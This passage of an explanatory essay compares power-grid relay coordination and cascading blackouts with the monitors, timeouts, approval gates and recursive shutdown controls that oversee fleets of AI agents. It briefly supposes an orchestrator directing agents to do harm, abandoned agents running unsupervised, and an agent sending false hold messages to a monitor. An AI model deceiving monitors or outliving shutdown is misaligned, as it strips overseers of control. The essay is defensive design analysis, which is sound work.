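Under the baseline option, an owner might never study two relays that were already badly coordinated when the owner recorded the baseline, if the fault current never changes much. FERC first proposed requiring an initial study. FERC's *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults and Specific Training* (2018) records that NERC and much of the industry objected to the cost, and that NERC thought most owners had already done such studies. FERC approved the standard without the requirement.

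NERC also argued that the 2011 blackout was irrelevant to PRC-027, because the schemes that clashed were remedial action schemes, which act on the wider grid instead of clearing a fault. That is a fair reading of the standard, and NERC regulates remedial action schemes separately. But the joint inquiry had discussed both schemes under the heading of protection system coordination, and their classification had no effect on the rise in current on the five lines.

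### Four monitors over one team

A company's agents may have several monitors with different owners. Suppose the example fleet works in 50 teams of 20. In each team, one agent is the orchestrator, which gives tasks to the other 19 and collects their results. The settings here are invented:

| Monitor | Owner | What it measures | What it can stop | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Model provider | One model's input and output | One response | 5 seconds |
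| Rate limiter | Cloud platform | Requests from an account | The account's requests | 1 minute |
| Approval gate | The company | One proposed action | That action | 30 minutes |
| Timeout | The company | Time since an agent last reported | The whole team | 10 minutes |

On the grid, protection with a longer reach waits longer. The company's timeout monitor can stop more agents than its approval gate, but it waits only a third as long. Different people in the company may have chosen the two waiting times, each for a good reason. The approval gate's developers gave reviewers time to think, and the orchestrator's developers wanted to notice crashed agents quickly.

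There is little evidence on how often such settings clash. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, says that data on real agent failures is scarce and that companies rarely publish the subtler failures they find internally.

### How a pause can stop a whole team

Suppose one of the 20 agents wants to pay a supplier.

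1. **0 minutes:** The approval gate holds the payment for review, and the agent waits.
2. **10 minutes:** The orchestrator has heard nothing from the agent. Its timeout treats the task as failed and stops the whole team.
3. **12 minutes:** A reviewer approves the payment, but the agent that requested it no longer exists.

If the company restarts the task, the new agent requests the same payment and the gate holds it again, so the team can't finish as long as reviews take 12 minutes.

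In a 12-minute wait, the agent would have missed about eight actions. If the team had been working for two hours without saving its progress, the timeout would erase the work of nearly 1,700 actions. Every monitor did what its developers intended. The timeout measures only silence, so it can't distinguish an agent waiting for approval from one that has crashed, just as a relay can get the same reading from a heavy load and a distant fault.

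This could happen often. With a single monitor at the middle setting, the fleet has 1,009 stops a day. Suppose each stop holds an agent for review, and review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of five minutes. About 13.5% of reviews would then last longer than 10 minutes, and the timeout would stop a team about 137 times a day across the fleet, or nearly three times per team. If the monitors' errors were independent, two-of-three voting would reduce the number of holds enough to bring these team stops below two a day across the fleet.

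### Setting the delays

The company could fix the order by working outwards from the fastest monitor, as an engineer does with relays:

| Monitor | Longest delay | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 5 seconds | It blocks the response and gives the agent a reason |
| Rate limiter | 1 minute | It refuses the request |
| Approval gate | 30 minutes | It refuses the action |
| Timeout for one agent | 35 minutes of silence | The orchestrator stops that agent |
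| Timeout for the team | 45 minutes of silence from every agent | The orchestrator stops the team |

The five minutes between the gate and the first timeout correspond to the 0.3 seconds between relays. After a refusal, the agent needs about 86 seconds for its next action, which could then spend another minute at the rate limiter and five seconds at the classifier. The total is about two and a half minutes, which the company doubles to five for safety. About 2.5 reviews a day would still take more than 30 minutes, but each would lead to one refused action instead of the loss of a team.

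With the longer delays, the orchestrator would take 35 minutes to notice a crashed agent, and about 17 more actions would be lost than before.

Monitors can avoid most of that drawback because, unlike many relays, they can easily exchange messages about what they are doing. The approval gate could send the orchestrator a message whenever it holds an action, and the orchestrator could stop its timer. The orchestrator could then keep the 10-minute timeout for agents that are silent without explanation. The gate should send the message, rather than the agent, because the agent could send a false one.

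This is a blocking signal, and it has the same weaknesses as blocking signals on the grid. If the message gets lost, the orchestrator stops the team by mistake. If the gate never withdraws it, a crashed agent could go unnoticed indefinitely. The gate should therefore repeat the message every minute, and the orchestrator should restart its clock if two messages in a row are missing or if the hold lasts more than 35 minutes. Barnes and colleagues describe a further precaution in one type of relay scheme, where the detector that sends the signal has to be more sensitive than the detector that permits a trip. Similarly, the gate should send its message as soon as it holds an action, well before any timeout expires.

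A version of the loadability rule would help with delays that no monitor causes. Suppose the longest legitimate silence in the busiest hour is six minutes, perhaps while an agent waits for software tests to finish. The timeout should then be at least 150% of that, or nine minutes, so the 10-minute setting is long enough. If the tests slow to eight minutes as the fleet grows, the minimum rises to 12 minutes and the 10-minute setting becomes too short.

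Some safety advice could disrupt the delays. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many cases each reviewer handles, and say that when there are too many, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The advice is sensible, but adding delay or pausing agents lengthens silences, so the company should check its timeouts before doing either.

The company also needs its own version of PRC-027, with a full study before the fleet starts work. It cannot make the model provider disclose every change to its classifier, but it can measure response times and repeat the study when the delay changes by 15%. Reid and colleagues suggest a suitable test, which is to deliberately introduce delayed responses, missing agents and corrupted messages and measure whether the system contains the problem, makes it worse or recovers. The study should include everything that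 can stop an agent, including timeouts, which developers may leave out because they think of them as ordinary error handling, much as the separation scheme went unstudied because it was labelled a "safety net".

### Recursive shutdown

Reid and colleagues propose three controls for a problem that arises when someone stops an orchestrator but the agents it launched carry on without supervision:

- **Recursive shutdown:** an orchestrator that is shutting down tells its agents to shut down too.
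- **Lifespan limits:** every agent stops after a set time.
- **Population and resource caps:** the platform limits how many agents can run at once, how fast they can send requests and how much computing they can use.

Recursive shutdown is clearly needed when an orchestrator is directing its team to do harm, because stopping the orchestrator alone would leave 19 agents following its instructions. But it increases the number of agents stopped by mistake. If the fleet's 1,000 daily false stops are spread evenly across all agents, 50 of them hit orchestrators. Each of those 50 stops 20 agents, so the number of agents stopped each day rises from 1,000 to 1,950, and every team loses its work about once a day.

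The company could require two of three monitors to agree before stopping an orchestrator. If the monitors' errors were independent, this would reduce false stops of orchestrators from 50 a day to about one a week. If the monitors shared a tenth of their false alarms, there would still be about five false stops a day. The two additional monitors would watch only 50 agents, so at 20% overhead each they would use as much computing as 20 agents.

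Recursive shutdown also depends on the orchestrator sending the order, which it cannot do if it has crashed. Lifespan limits then act as backup protection. With a limit of eight hours, an abandoned agent would run for another four hours on average and take about 167 more actions. If someone stopped the orchestrator because it was doing harm, those actions could be riskier than the fleet's usual ones.

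A shorter limit would interrupt legitimate long tasks. The company could instead have each agent stop if it has not heard from its orchestrator for longer than any pause the orchestrator might undergo. If agents waited only 10 minutes, a 30-minute review of the orchestrator would stop all 19 of them, which is the earlier failure in the opposite direction. With a 35-minute wait, an abandoned agent would take at most about 24 more actions. The eight-hour limit would still be useful against a faulty orchestrator that keeps sending messages.

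Caps limit the damage when shutdown fails repeatedly. Suppose a team may run at most 50 agents besides its orchestrator, and two failed shutdowns leave 38 abandoned agents running. The third attempt can start only 12 of the 19 agents it needs, which stops the numbers growing and alerts the company to the problem. A shared cap on requests is riskier, because abandoned agents could use up the allowance and leave none for healthy agents or stop orders. Stop orders and hold messages should therefore have a separate allowance.

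## How one unnecessary stop leads to others

In both 1965 and 2003, when some lines tripped, their power shifted to healthy lines and pushed them past their relays' settings, so those lines tripped too. Engineers call this a cascade, because each disconnection makes further ones more likely.

Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) explain in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* that when a line trips, its power automatically shifts to other lines according to circuit laws, and flows change throughout the network. The next line to trip may therefore be far from the first. Cascades also become more likely as demand rises, because a busy line shifts more power when it trips and the other lines have less spare capacity.

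### The branching model

The simplest mathematical description of a cascade is a branching process, a kind of model that also describes epidemics. Outages happen in stages, and each one leads to a random number of outages in the next stage, λ on average. If θ outages start the sequence, the next stage has θλ on average, the one after that has θλ², and the expected total is

θ + θλ + θλ² + … = θ/(1 − λ)

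as long as λ is below 1. One initial trip gives a total of 2 trips on average when λ is 0.5, and 10 when λ is 0.9. If λ is above 1, the sequence may still die out by chance, but otherwise it grows until there is little left to disconnect.

Individual cases vary widely around the averages. The table assumes that the number of further outages each outage leads to follows a Poisson distribution, which is reasonable when many components each have a small chance of failing.

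| λ | Average total from one trip | Chance of no further trips | Chance of 10 or more in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 1.4 | 75% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 19% |

Even at 0.9, two in five trips cause no further trips, while about one in 60 leads to a total of 100 or more. An owner who saw only a few trips could easily think the grid was safe.

### Estimates from outage records

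Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, estimated λ from 8,864 automatic line outages recorded over ten years at a North American utility. The records don't show which outage led to which, so they grouped the outages by time. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one. Within a cascade, they counted a gap of more than a minute as the start of a new stage.

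| Stage | Outages | Outages per outage in the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6,254 | |
| 1 | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 434 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 227 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.68 |

Over all stages together, λ, the average number of outages that each outage causes in the next stage, was 0.29. After stage 4 it fluctuated around 0.75. At that value, an outage leads to an average of three more over the rest of the cascade, whereas an initial outage leads to only about 0.4 more. Dobson and Carreras concluded that reducing λ in the early stages is the more effective way to prevent long cascades.

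An earlier estimate from a different grid is similar. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) covers about 200 lines over nine years. Of 396 outages, 100 came after the initial stage, which gives a λ of about 0.25.

The rise in λ could mean that each outage weakens the grid. It could also mean that only outages on bad days reach stage 4, so the later figures describe a grid that was already in trouble when the cascade began. The records can't separate the two explanations. Ren and Dobson also warn that the model does not mean that each outage causes the ones that follow, because lightning that hits two unrelated lines half an hour apart would count as a cascade.

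Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, analysed 10,942 outages over 14 years and fitted a curve to the number of stages in each cascade. On that curve, 0.5% of all cascades reach ten stages or more, compared with 3.7% of cascades during storms. Some of that difference must come from storms damaging several lines directly. Time of day may be a better guide to the effect of load. On the curve, 1.0% of cascades between 3 and 8 p.m., when demand peaks, reach ten stages or more, compared with 0.4% at other times, though thunderstorms are also common on summer afternoons.

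All these estimates count every automatic outage, whether or not the relay was right to trip. They measure how far outages spread, but not how many of the later outages were unnecessary.

### How load determines λ

In the 2007 paper, Dobson and colleagues describe a simple model called CASCADE that shows why load has such a strong effect. It has 1,000 identical components, each of which fails if its load exceeds 1. Their starting loads are spread evenly between some minimum and 1. Each failure adds 0.0004 to the load on every other component, so any component that was within 0.0004 of the limit also fails.

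If the average load is 0.6, the loads range from 0.2 to 1. With 1,000 components spread over that range, an average of 0.5 are within 0.0004 of the limit, so λ is 0.5. At an average load of 0.8, λ is 1. At 0.9, the loads range from 0.8 to 1, and λ is 2. At that load, an initial disturbance of 0.0004 makes every component fail in 80% of cases and none fail in 14%, and outcomes in between are rare.

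The average load rises by only half between the first case and the last, but the likely outcome changes from a few failures to complete collapse. Dobson and colleagues call the load at which λ reaches 1 the critical point, and propose that operators treat it as a limit in addition to the usual limits on current and voltage.

### A simulation with hidden failures

CASCADE has no relays and no circuit laws. Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005), in *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances*, built a more realistic simulation in which faulty relays help the cascade along. It runs as follows:

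1. Pick a line at random and disconnect it.
2. Calculate the new flow on every line.
3. Disconnect any line whose flow exceeds its limit.
4. If no line is over its limit, look at the lines that share a substation with the last one to trip. A hidden failure in any of their relays may now cause a wrong trip. The base probability is 1%, and each relay gets only one chance to fail in this way.
5. After every three trips, or if the grid splits, adjust the generators and disconnect as few customers as possible to bring all flows within limits.
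6. Repeat until nothing more trips, then record how much supply customers have lost.

Chen and colleagues ran the simulation on two networks, a standard test network with 118 substations and a simplified version of the western North American grid with 179. On the test network, the expected loss began to rise sharply when lines carried an average of 79% of their limits.

Near that load, blackout sizes roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of size divides the probability by about the same factor. At a lower load, the distribution was closer to an exponential, in which each additional megawatt divides the probability by the same factor. Very large blackouts are far more likely under a power law. Records of real blackouts in North America also look more like a power law.

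Chen and colleagues then tried three remedies on the western network:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Spare generating capacity raised from 1% to 20% | Large blackouts become much rarer, and the power law gives way to something closer to an exponential |
| Fewer hidden failures in relays | Large blackouts become rarer, but the power law remains |
| Flows corrected after every trip instead of every fourth | Expected loss falls by almost 60% |

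Given the second result, repairing relays alone is unlikely to prevent cascades. Reducing hidden failures helps, but relays working exactly as set will still disconnect overloaded lines. Spare capacity and a fast response limit the damage from both kinds of trip. However, spare generating capacity helps only temporarily if demand keeps growing and nobody adds lines.

The agreement with real blackouts is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen and colleagues estimated the probability of a hidden failure partly by adjusting it until the simulation matched the records. The simulation also ignores voltage problems and lets only one line trip at a time. Chen and colleagues call their results qualitative, so the 60% should not be taken as a forecast for any real grid.

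### When preventing small blackouts leads to larger ones

The simulation keeps the grid fixed, but real grids change over the years, partly in response to blackouts. Dobson and colleagues argue that these changes can undo a safety measure. They found that an upgrade that first makes blackouts less frequent could eventually make large ones more frequent. Newman, Carreras and colleagues later studied such effects in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, using a simulated grid whose owners keep upgrading it.

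The argument depends on three assumptions: demand grows steadily, by about 2% a year; economic pressure pushes owners to use whatever spare capacity they have; and owners respond to a blackout by strengthening the equipment involved in it. Growing demand therefore moves the grid closer to the critical point, and the upgrades that follow blackouts move it back. A measure that suppresses small blackouts removes the reason for many of those upgrades. Demand then keeps using up spare capacity until a disturbance occurs that the measure can't contain, and by then the whole grid is heavily loaded.

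This result comes from simulated grids, and Dobson and colleagues claim it only for some methods of suppressing small blackouts. The effect would be weaker if demand stopped growing, or if owners kept a fixed amount of spare capacity regardless of their recent record. Dobson and colleagues also note that engineers respond to near misses, though less intensely than to blackouts. If engineers took near misses as seriously as blackouts, suppressing small blackouts would do much less to hide the danger.

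A company with a fleet of agents could easily meet all three assumptions. Its work grows, idle agents look like a waste of money, and it buys more capacity after something goes wrong. If its software absorbs every minor overload, the company should record those overloads and use that record to decide how much capacity to add.

### Whether agents can cascade at all

A serious objection to the comparison with power grids is that agents have no equivalent of circuit laws. When a power line trips, its current has to flow elsewhere immediately, but a stopped agent's work can wait. If each agent works for a different customer and nobody reassigns its tasks, stopping one has no effect on the others, and λ is zero.

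Software often reassigns a stopped agent's work anyway. An orchestrator may give it to the rest of the team, or agents may take tasks from a shared queue, so fewer agents do the same amount of work. But moving work does not by itself cause more stops, because at the middle setting the example fleet's monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, whichever agents take them.

Stops can cascade only if a stop creates extra work or if busier agents are more likely to be stopped. Lost progress is a common source of extra work. Suppose a team of 20 agents has a two-hour job that takes 1,667 actions. If the team saves its progress, it can expect about 1.7 false stops. If any false stop forces it to restart the job, it has only a 19% chance of finishing each attempt. On average it will need more than five attempts, with 4.3 false stops and about 2,600 extra actions. Those extra actions also take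 up the monitor's time, and any of them could be harmful.

So the objection is right about independent agents, and also about agents that share work but save their progress, as long as their monitors ignore how busy the agents are. The company can therefore use its software to choose how much of the grid's problem to recreate, a choice grid operators don't have.

### A load limit in the example fleet

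Suppose the company has enough work to keep 900 agents fully busy and shares it equally among all 1,000, so each works at 90% of capacity. The company adds a monitor that stops any agent working at more than 95%, in case it is out of control. An orchestrator immediately shares a stopped agent's work among the others.

| Agents out of service | Load on each of the others |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 21 | 91.9% |
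| 52 | 94.9% |
| 53 | 95.04% |

After 53 stops, the remaining 947 agents all exceed the limit, and the monitor stops them too. None of them has done anything wrong.

The company's other monitors could bring the fleet much of the way to a shutdown. At about 1,009 stops a day, each lasting half an hour, an average of 21 agents are on hold at any time, which is safe. If reviewers fell behind and each stop lasted 76 minutes, the average would rise to 53. Any-of-three voting would cause 3,000 false stops a day and keep about 63 agents on hold even with half-hour reviews, so the fleet would shut down soon after the company adopted it.

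Sharing the work less equally makes the fleet more fragile. Suppose the agents' loads are spread evenly between 85% and 95%. The average is still 90%, but about 100 agents are now within one percentage point of the limit. A single stop adds about 0.09 percentage points to each remaining agent's load, which pushes about nine of them over the limit. With a λ of about nine, the first false stop would almost certainly cause the whole fleet to fail.

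The company could break the loop by letting a stopped agent's tasks wait until a reviewer released the agent. The load on the other agents would then stay at 90% however many stopped. If half of the waiting tasks were urgent and had to go to other agents, the equally loaded fleet could lose 100 agents, instead of 52, before the rest went over the limit.

The company should also ask why the limit exists. A heavy load is poor evidence that an agent is doing harm, just as it was poor evidence of a short circuit in 2003. The relay rule that followed requires settings well above any load a line may legitimately carry. An agent that normally works at 90% leaves no room for such a margin, so the company would do better to drop the load limit and look for signs of harm directly.

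### Amazon's outage of October 2025

The closest real record comes from ordinary cloud software. On 19 and 20 October 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, had a long outage at its data centres in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* gives the sequence, in Pacific time:

- **11:48 p.m.:** A timing error between two copies of an automatic program deletes the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use.
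- **2:25 a.m.:** Engineers finish restoring the addresses, but AWS still can't start new servers for customers.
- **5:28 a.m.:** New servers begin to start again. A backlog delays the network settings that they need, and some run for a while without a working connection.
- **5:30 a.m.:** Customers begin to see connection errors from the load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many servers.
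- **6:52 a.m.:** AWS's monitoring detects the problem with the load balancers.
- **9:36 a.m.:** Engineers switch off part of the automatic protection, and the connection errors stop.

The load balancers use automatic tests, called health checks, to take faulty equipment out of service. The health-check system began using new servers before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed on healthy equipment. The equipment went back into service when it passed the next check, but it could then fail another.

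All this switching increased the load on the health-check system and slowed it down. The delays triggered a second protection, automatic failover, which moves traffic away from an entire group of data centres. This took even more working capacity out of service. If an application's remaining capacity couldn't handle its traffic, its users got connection errors. The false health-check results also led other automation to shut down servers. This left parts of Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, short of capacity when replacements were hard to start.

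At 9:36 the engineers disabled automatic failover, which brought all the healthy equipment back into service. They left it off for about four and a half hours, until servers were starting normally again. This was risky, because a group of data centres that really had failed might have kept receiving traffic, but it was apparently the right decision.

AWS has since promised a velocity control mechanism to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover.

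The outage shows that protective software can remove healthy equipment on a large scale and that people may have to disable the software to recover. It is less clear evidence of load redistribution, because AWS does not report that traffic moving to the remaining equipment made that equipment fail its own checks, which is what happened to lines in 2003. In the loop AWS describes, false results gave the monitor more work, and the extra work made its results worse. The health checks did not start the outage. AWS gives no figures for how much healthy capacity they removed, so nobody outside the company can estimate λ from its account.

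### Retry storms and metastable failure

Between 2:25 and 5:28 a.m., AWS could not start new servers on physical machines whose leases had expired. A lease is a kind of temporary registration that AWS's management system has to renew with each machine every few minutes. The system needs DynamoDB to do so, and many leases ran out during the database outage. Servers that customers were already using kept running.

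When the database came back, the system tried to renew all the missing leases at once. There were so many that each attempt timed out before it finished and went back in the queue. The system was busy but made no progress, which AWS calls "congestive collapse", and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the machines that ran the system, which emptied their queues. About 75 minutes later every lease was in place.

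Software engineers call a flood of repeated requests a retry storm. They call a failure metastable if it sustains itself after its original cause is gone. The leases were not back until about three hours after AWS fixed the database.

A monitor that must approve actions before they run could fail in the same way. Suppose the example fleet's monitor can review 20 actions a second, and the agents normally submit 11.6. A request expires after 40 seconds, and the agent then resubmits it. The monitor reviews requests in order, including expired ones.

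1. **The trigger.** The monitor goes down for one minute.
2. **The backlog.** When it returns, about 930 requests are waiting, including repeats. It needs 46 seconds to get through that many, so new requests expire before their turn.
3. **The storm.** Soon all 1,000 agents are waiting, and each submits a new request every 40 seconds. That is 25 requests a second, and the monitor can review only 20.

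The queue now grows indefinitely. The monitor runs at full speed, but every answer comes too late, and no agent can do anything. A one-minute fault has stopped the whole fleet, although the monitor never classified any agent as harmful. Normal traffic would keep the monitor only 58% busy, so a company that looked only at average load would think it had plenty of spare capacity.

Small changes would prevent this. If requests expired after 60 seconds, 1,000 waiting agents would submit 16.7 requests a second, and the monitor would catch up. The monitor could also discard expired requests without reviewing them, or agents could wait longer after each failed attempt. AWS plans to limit incoming work in one of its systems according to the length of the queue. The fleet could do the same by telling agents to hold their requests whenever the queue is too long for the monitor to answer in time.

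Retry storms also weaken the objection that agents are not bound by physics. They can happen without anyone reassigning work, because the agents affect each other only by sharing a monitor and repeatedly sending it requests.

### Capping how much a monitor may remove

If the company in the example insists on keeping its load monitor, it could set a limit like the one AWS promised. The fleet can lose 52 agents before the rest exceed 95%, so the monitor could stop an agent only while fewer than 52 are out of service. Once 52 are out, the monitor would leave busy agents running and page a person.

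The limit has to count every agent that is out of service, whatever stopped it. A limit of 52 on the load monitor alone would fail, because the other monitors already keep about 21 agents out of service on average, which would bring the total to about 73. Separate limits can fail even when each one looks cautious. Three monitors limited to 30 agents each could together remove 90. AWS's limit applies to each load balancer separately, so it may have the same weakness if many load balancers go wrong at once.

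A cap would also be dangerous if an attacker took control of 200 agents, because a monitor that could stop only 52 would leave 148 doing harm. The case for a cap is strongest for monitors that react to load, silence or failed health checks, since many such signals at once often mean that something the agents share has broken. If a monitor has direct evidence of harm, the company should not cap its stops, and should keep the stopped agents' work from moving to the others. The monitor could then stop all 200 without overloading the remaining 800, though a fifth of the company's work would be delayed.

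## Many monitors with the same settings acting at once

In a cascade, one disconnection leads to another. Protective devices can also trip together without affecting each other, because they detect the same disturbance and have the same settings. Each device may follow its rule correctly while the group disconnects more than the grid can lose and keep running.

In the branching model, shared settings raise θ, the number of outages that start the sequence, rather than λ, the number that each outage causes. If 1,000 devices trip on the same signal, θ is 1,000, and the grid loses all of them even if λ is zero.

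Operators hold enough generation in reserve to cover the largest single loss they expect. If many small power plants have the same setting, they can all stop at once, and their combined loss can exceed that reserve.

### California, 16 August 2016

Solar plants use inverters to convert the direct current from their panels into alternating current for the grid. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused 15 short circuits on transmission lines in Southern California. Relays cleared all of them normally. In response to one that lasted about 42 milliseconds, solar plants across the region cut their output by 1,178 megawatts. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the short circuit did not itself disconnect any solar plants.

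About 700 megawatts tripped because inverters misread the grid's frequency. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz, but the inverters measured less than 57 hertz and were set to trip within 10 milliseconds at that reading.

The error came from the way inverters measure frequency. A short circuit can suddenly shift the timing of the voltage wave, and an inverter that measures only a brief stretch of the wave registers the shift as a change in frequency. At 60 hertz, the wave advances 360 degrees in 16.7 milliseconds. If a fault sets it back by 18 degrees, it advances only 342 degrees in that time, which gives a reading of 57 hertz. Measured over a full second, the same shift would give a reading of 59.95 hertz.

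Another 450 megawatts or so stopped because of low voltage. Many inverters had a setting that made them pause when voltage fell below 90% of normal. They stayed connected but fed no current into the grid, and after the voltage recovered they took about two minutes to return to full output. Roughly 100 megawatts more tripped on excess current, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found. (These figures are rounded and add up to slightly more than the measured total.)

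The manufacturer of the inverters that misread the frequency agreed with California's grid operator to make them wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds before tripping on high frequency. A false reading that lasts a few hundredths of a second would then end long before the inverter could trip. NERC recommended that the inverters that paused return to full output within five seconds. At least one manufacturer said that stopping the pauses altogether would require major modification or possibly replacement of about 40% of its installed inverters.

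Once the local utility and the grid operator knew what to look for, they found ten more such losses by May 2017, three of them on the day of the fire. The wider problem continued after the correction. NERC and WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists losses of 1,046, 532 and 698 megawatts between March and May 2024. All three involved solar plants, and two also involved wind farms. Relays had again cleared every initial fault properly.

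### Northern Virginia, 10 July 2024

Data centres have backup power supplies that switch the computers to batteries when the grid's voltage drops. The batteries last only long enough to cover a brief disturbance or to start a generator. After a single dip, many of these systems return to grid power almost at once.

Some data centres also count the dips and switch to backup power if too many occur within a set time, typically three in one minute. They then stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. It is a sensible precaution for a single data centre, since repeated dips may mean the grid is about to fail.

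On 10 July 2024 a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning broke down and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays disconnected the line, and automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it three times from each end, in case the fault had gone. Most of these attempts caused another short circuit and another dip. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* gives the times:

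| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms |

About 1,500 megawatts of data centre load in Virginia disconnected from the grid, including 1,260 megawatts that disconnected at the third voltage dip and stayed disconnected for hours. The relays and the reconnecting equipment worked as designed, and apparently so did the data centres' counters. The loss of demand pushed frequency up to 60.047 hertz and voltage to 107% of normal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it, and the event did no serious harm. Wind farms in South Australia had a similar limit on voltage dips in 2016, but the grid there lost generation rather than demand.

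NERC advised utilities to model such loads and to allow for them when setting automatic reconnection. The table suggests that if the utility had waited 45 seconds longer before the third dip and kept the later intervals the same, no minute would have contained three dips. Some groups of three would have avoided the limit by less than half a second, though, so a utility would want to wait even longer.

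Despite this advice, another 1,500 megawatts or so left the grid in the same area in February 2025. On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service, and 2,970 megawatts of data centres disconnected. Losing so much demand raised the voltage, and 1,099 megawatts more disconnected in response. Total demand on the grid operated by PJM fell by about 3,800 megawatts, and PJM called the event the largest of its kind in its history. Most of the loss came from the shared response to the first voltage dip. The second wave was about 37% as large as the first, so in the branching model θ was very large and λ was well below 1.

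### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal and was the first in Europe caused by excess voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Their final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (March 2026), attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output and disconnections of power plants.

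A plant can hold down the voltage around it by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When they produced less, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. If a plant disconnected because the voltage was too high, it stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further for the plants still connected.

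The megawatts of the three large trips come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect (355 MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
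| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that the initial fall in output removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption. The Granada trip removed another 165.

The three trips grew from 355 to 727 to 928 megawatts. This growth is consistent with λ above 1, but three groups of plants are far too few for an estimate, and other causes were also raising the voltage. So the Iberian blackout was partly a cascade, but it was also a case of shared settings, because the highest voltage allowed on the Spanish grid was at or just below the level at which its plants could disconnect. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the rules let voltage on the 400-kilovolt network reach 435 kilovolts at times. Plants had to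 stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

Some plants disconnected before the voltage reached even that limit. The panel found overvoltage settings below the required level and relays that tripped with no delay to let a brief rise pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements. Just before the Granada trip, the 400-kilovolt network there was at only 417.9 kilovolts. That reading alone does not prove a breach, because some relays measured the voltage elsewhere, such as on the far side of a transformer, where it could already have been too high. Near Badajoz, one trip was recorded at 435.4 kilovolts, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that the loss of the plant may already have affected that reading.

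Correct settings might have delayed the blackout, but it is unclear whether they would have prevented it. The voltage later passed 435 kilovolts, where even plants with correct settings could disconnect. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Automatic schemes that disconnect customers worked as designed, but their designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage, so it was the wrong remedy when the voltage was already too high.

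The panel recommended that plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage instead of to their own output, and that Spain keep its network within the European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts. It also asked grid operators to check the plants' protection. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), these checks should cover the thresholds, the minimum delays and where each relay measures voltage. The panel also recommended investigating unexpected trips on ordinary days, though all of its recommendations are voluntary.

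Operators could also look for the danger in advance. Albustami and Taha built a tool that takes the current state of the grid, tries out possible events, and calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay before the relay would have time to act. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a further trip within that time. Its predictions depend on the relays' settings, and the panel found that many actual settings differed from what the rules required.

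### Ride-through rules

The usual remedy for shared trips is a ride-through rule, which requires equipment to stay connected for a minimum time while voltage or frequency is within a stated band. NERC's standard PRC-024 set these times for low frequency in western North America when the Blue Cut fire broke out:

| Frequency | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 59.4 Hz | No limit |
| 59.4 Hz or below | 180 seconds |
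| 58.4 Hz or below | 30 seconds |
| 57.8 Hz or below | 7.5 seconds |
| 57.3 Hz or below | 0.75 seconds |
| 57.0 Hz or below | None |

The times get shorter because a larger deviation can damage a generator sooner. The rule is therefore a compromise between preventing damage to each plant and keeping the grid from losing many plants at once.

Many manufacturers misunderstood the last row, where the table used the words "instantaneous trip" for 57 hertz. They believed that their inverters had to trip at that frequency, but the standard only allowed plants to trip if they needed to. Some manufacturers and owners also thought that a pause did not count as a trip, so they let inverters stop producing power inside the band where the standard required them to stay connected. NERC recommended reviewing the wording on both points.

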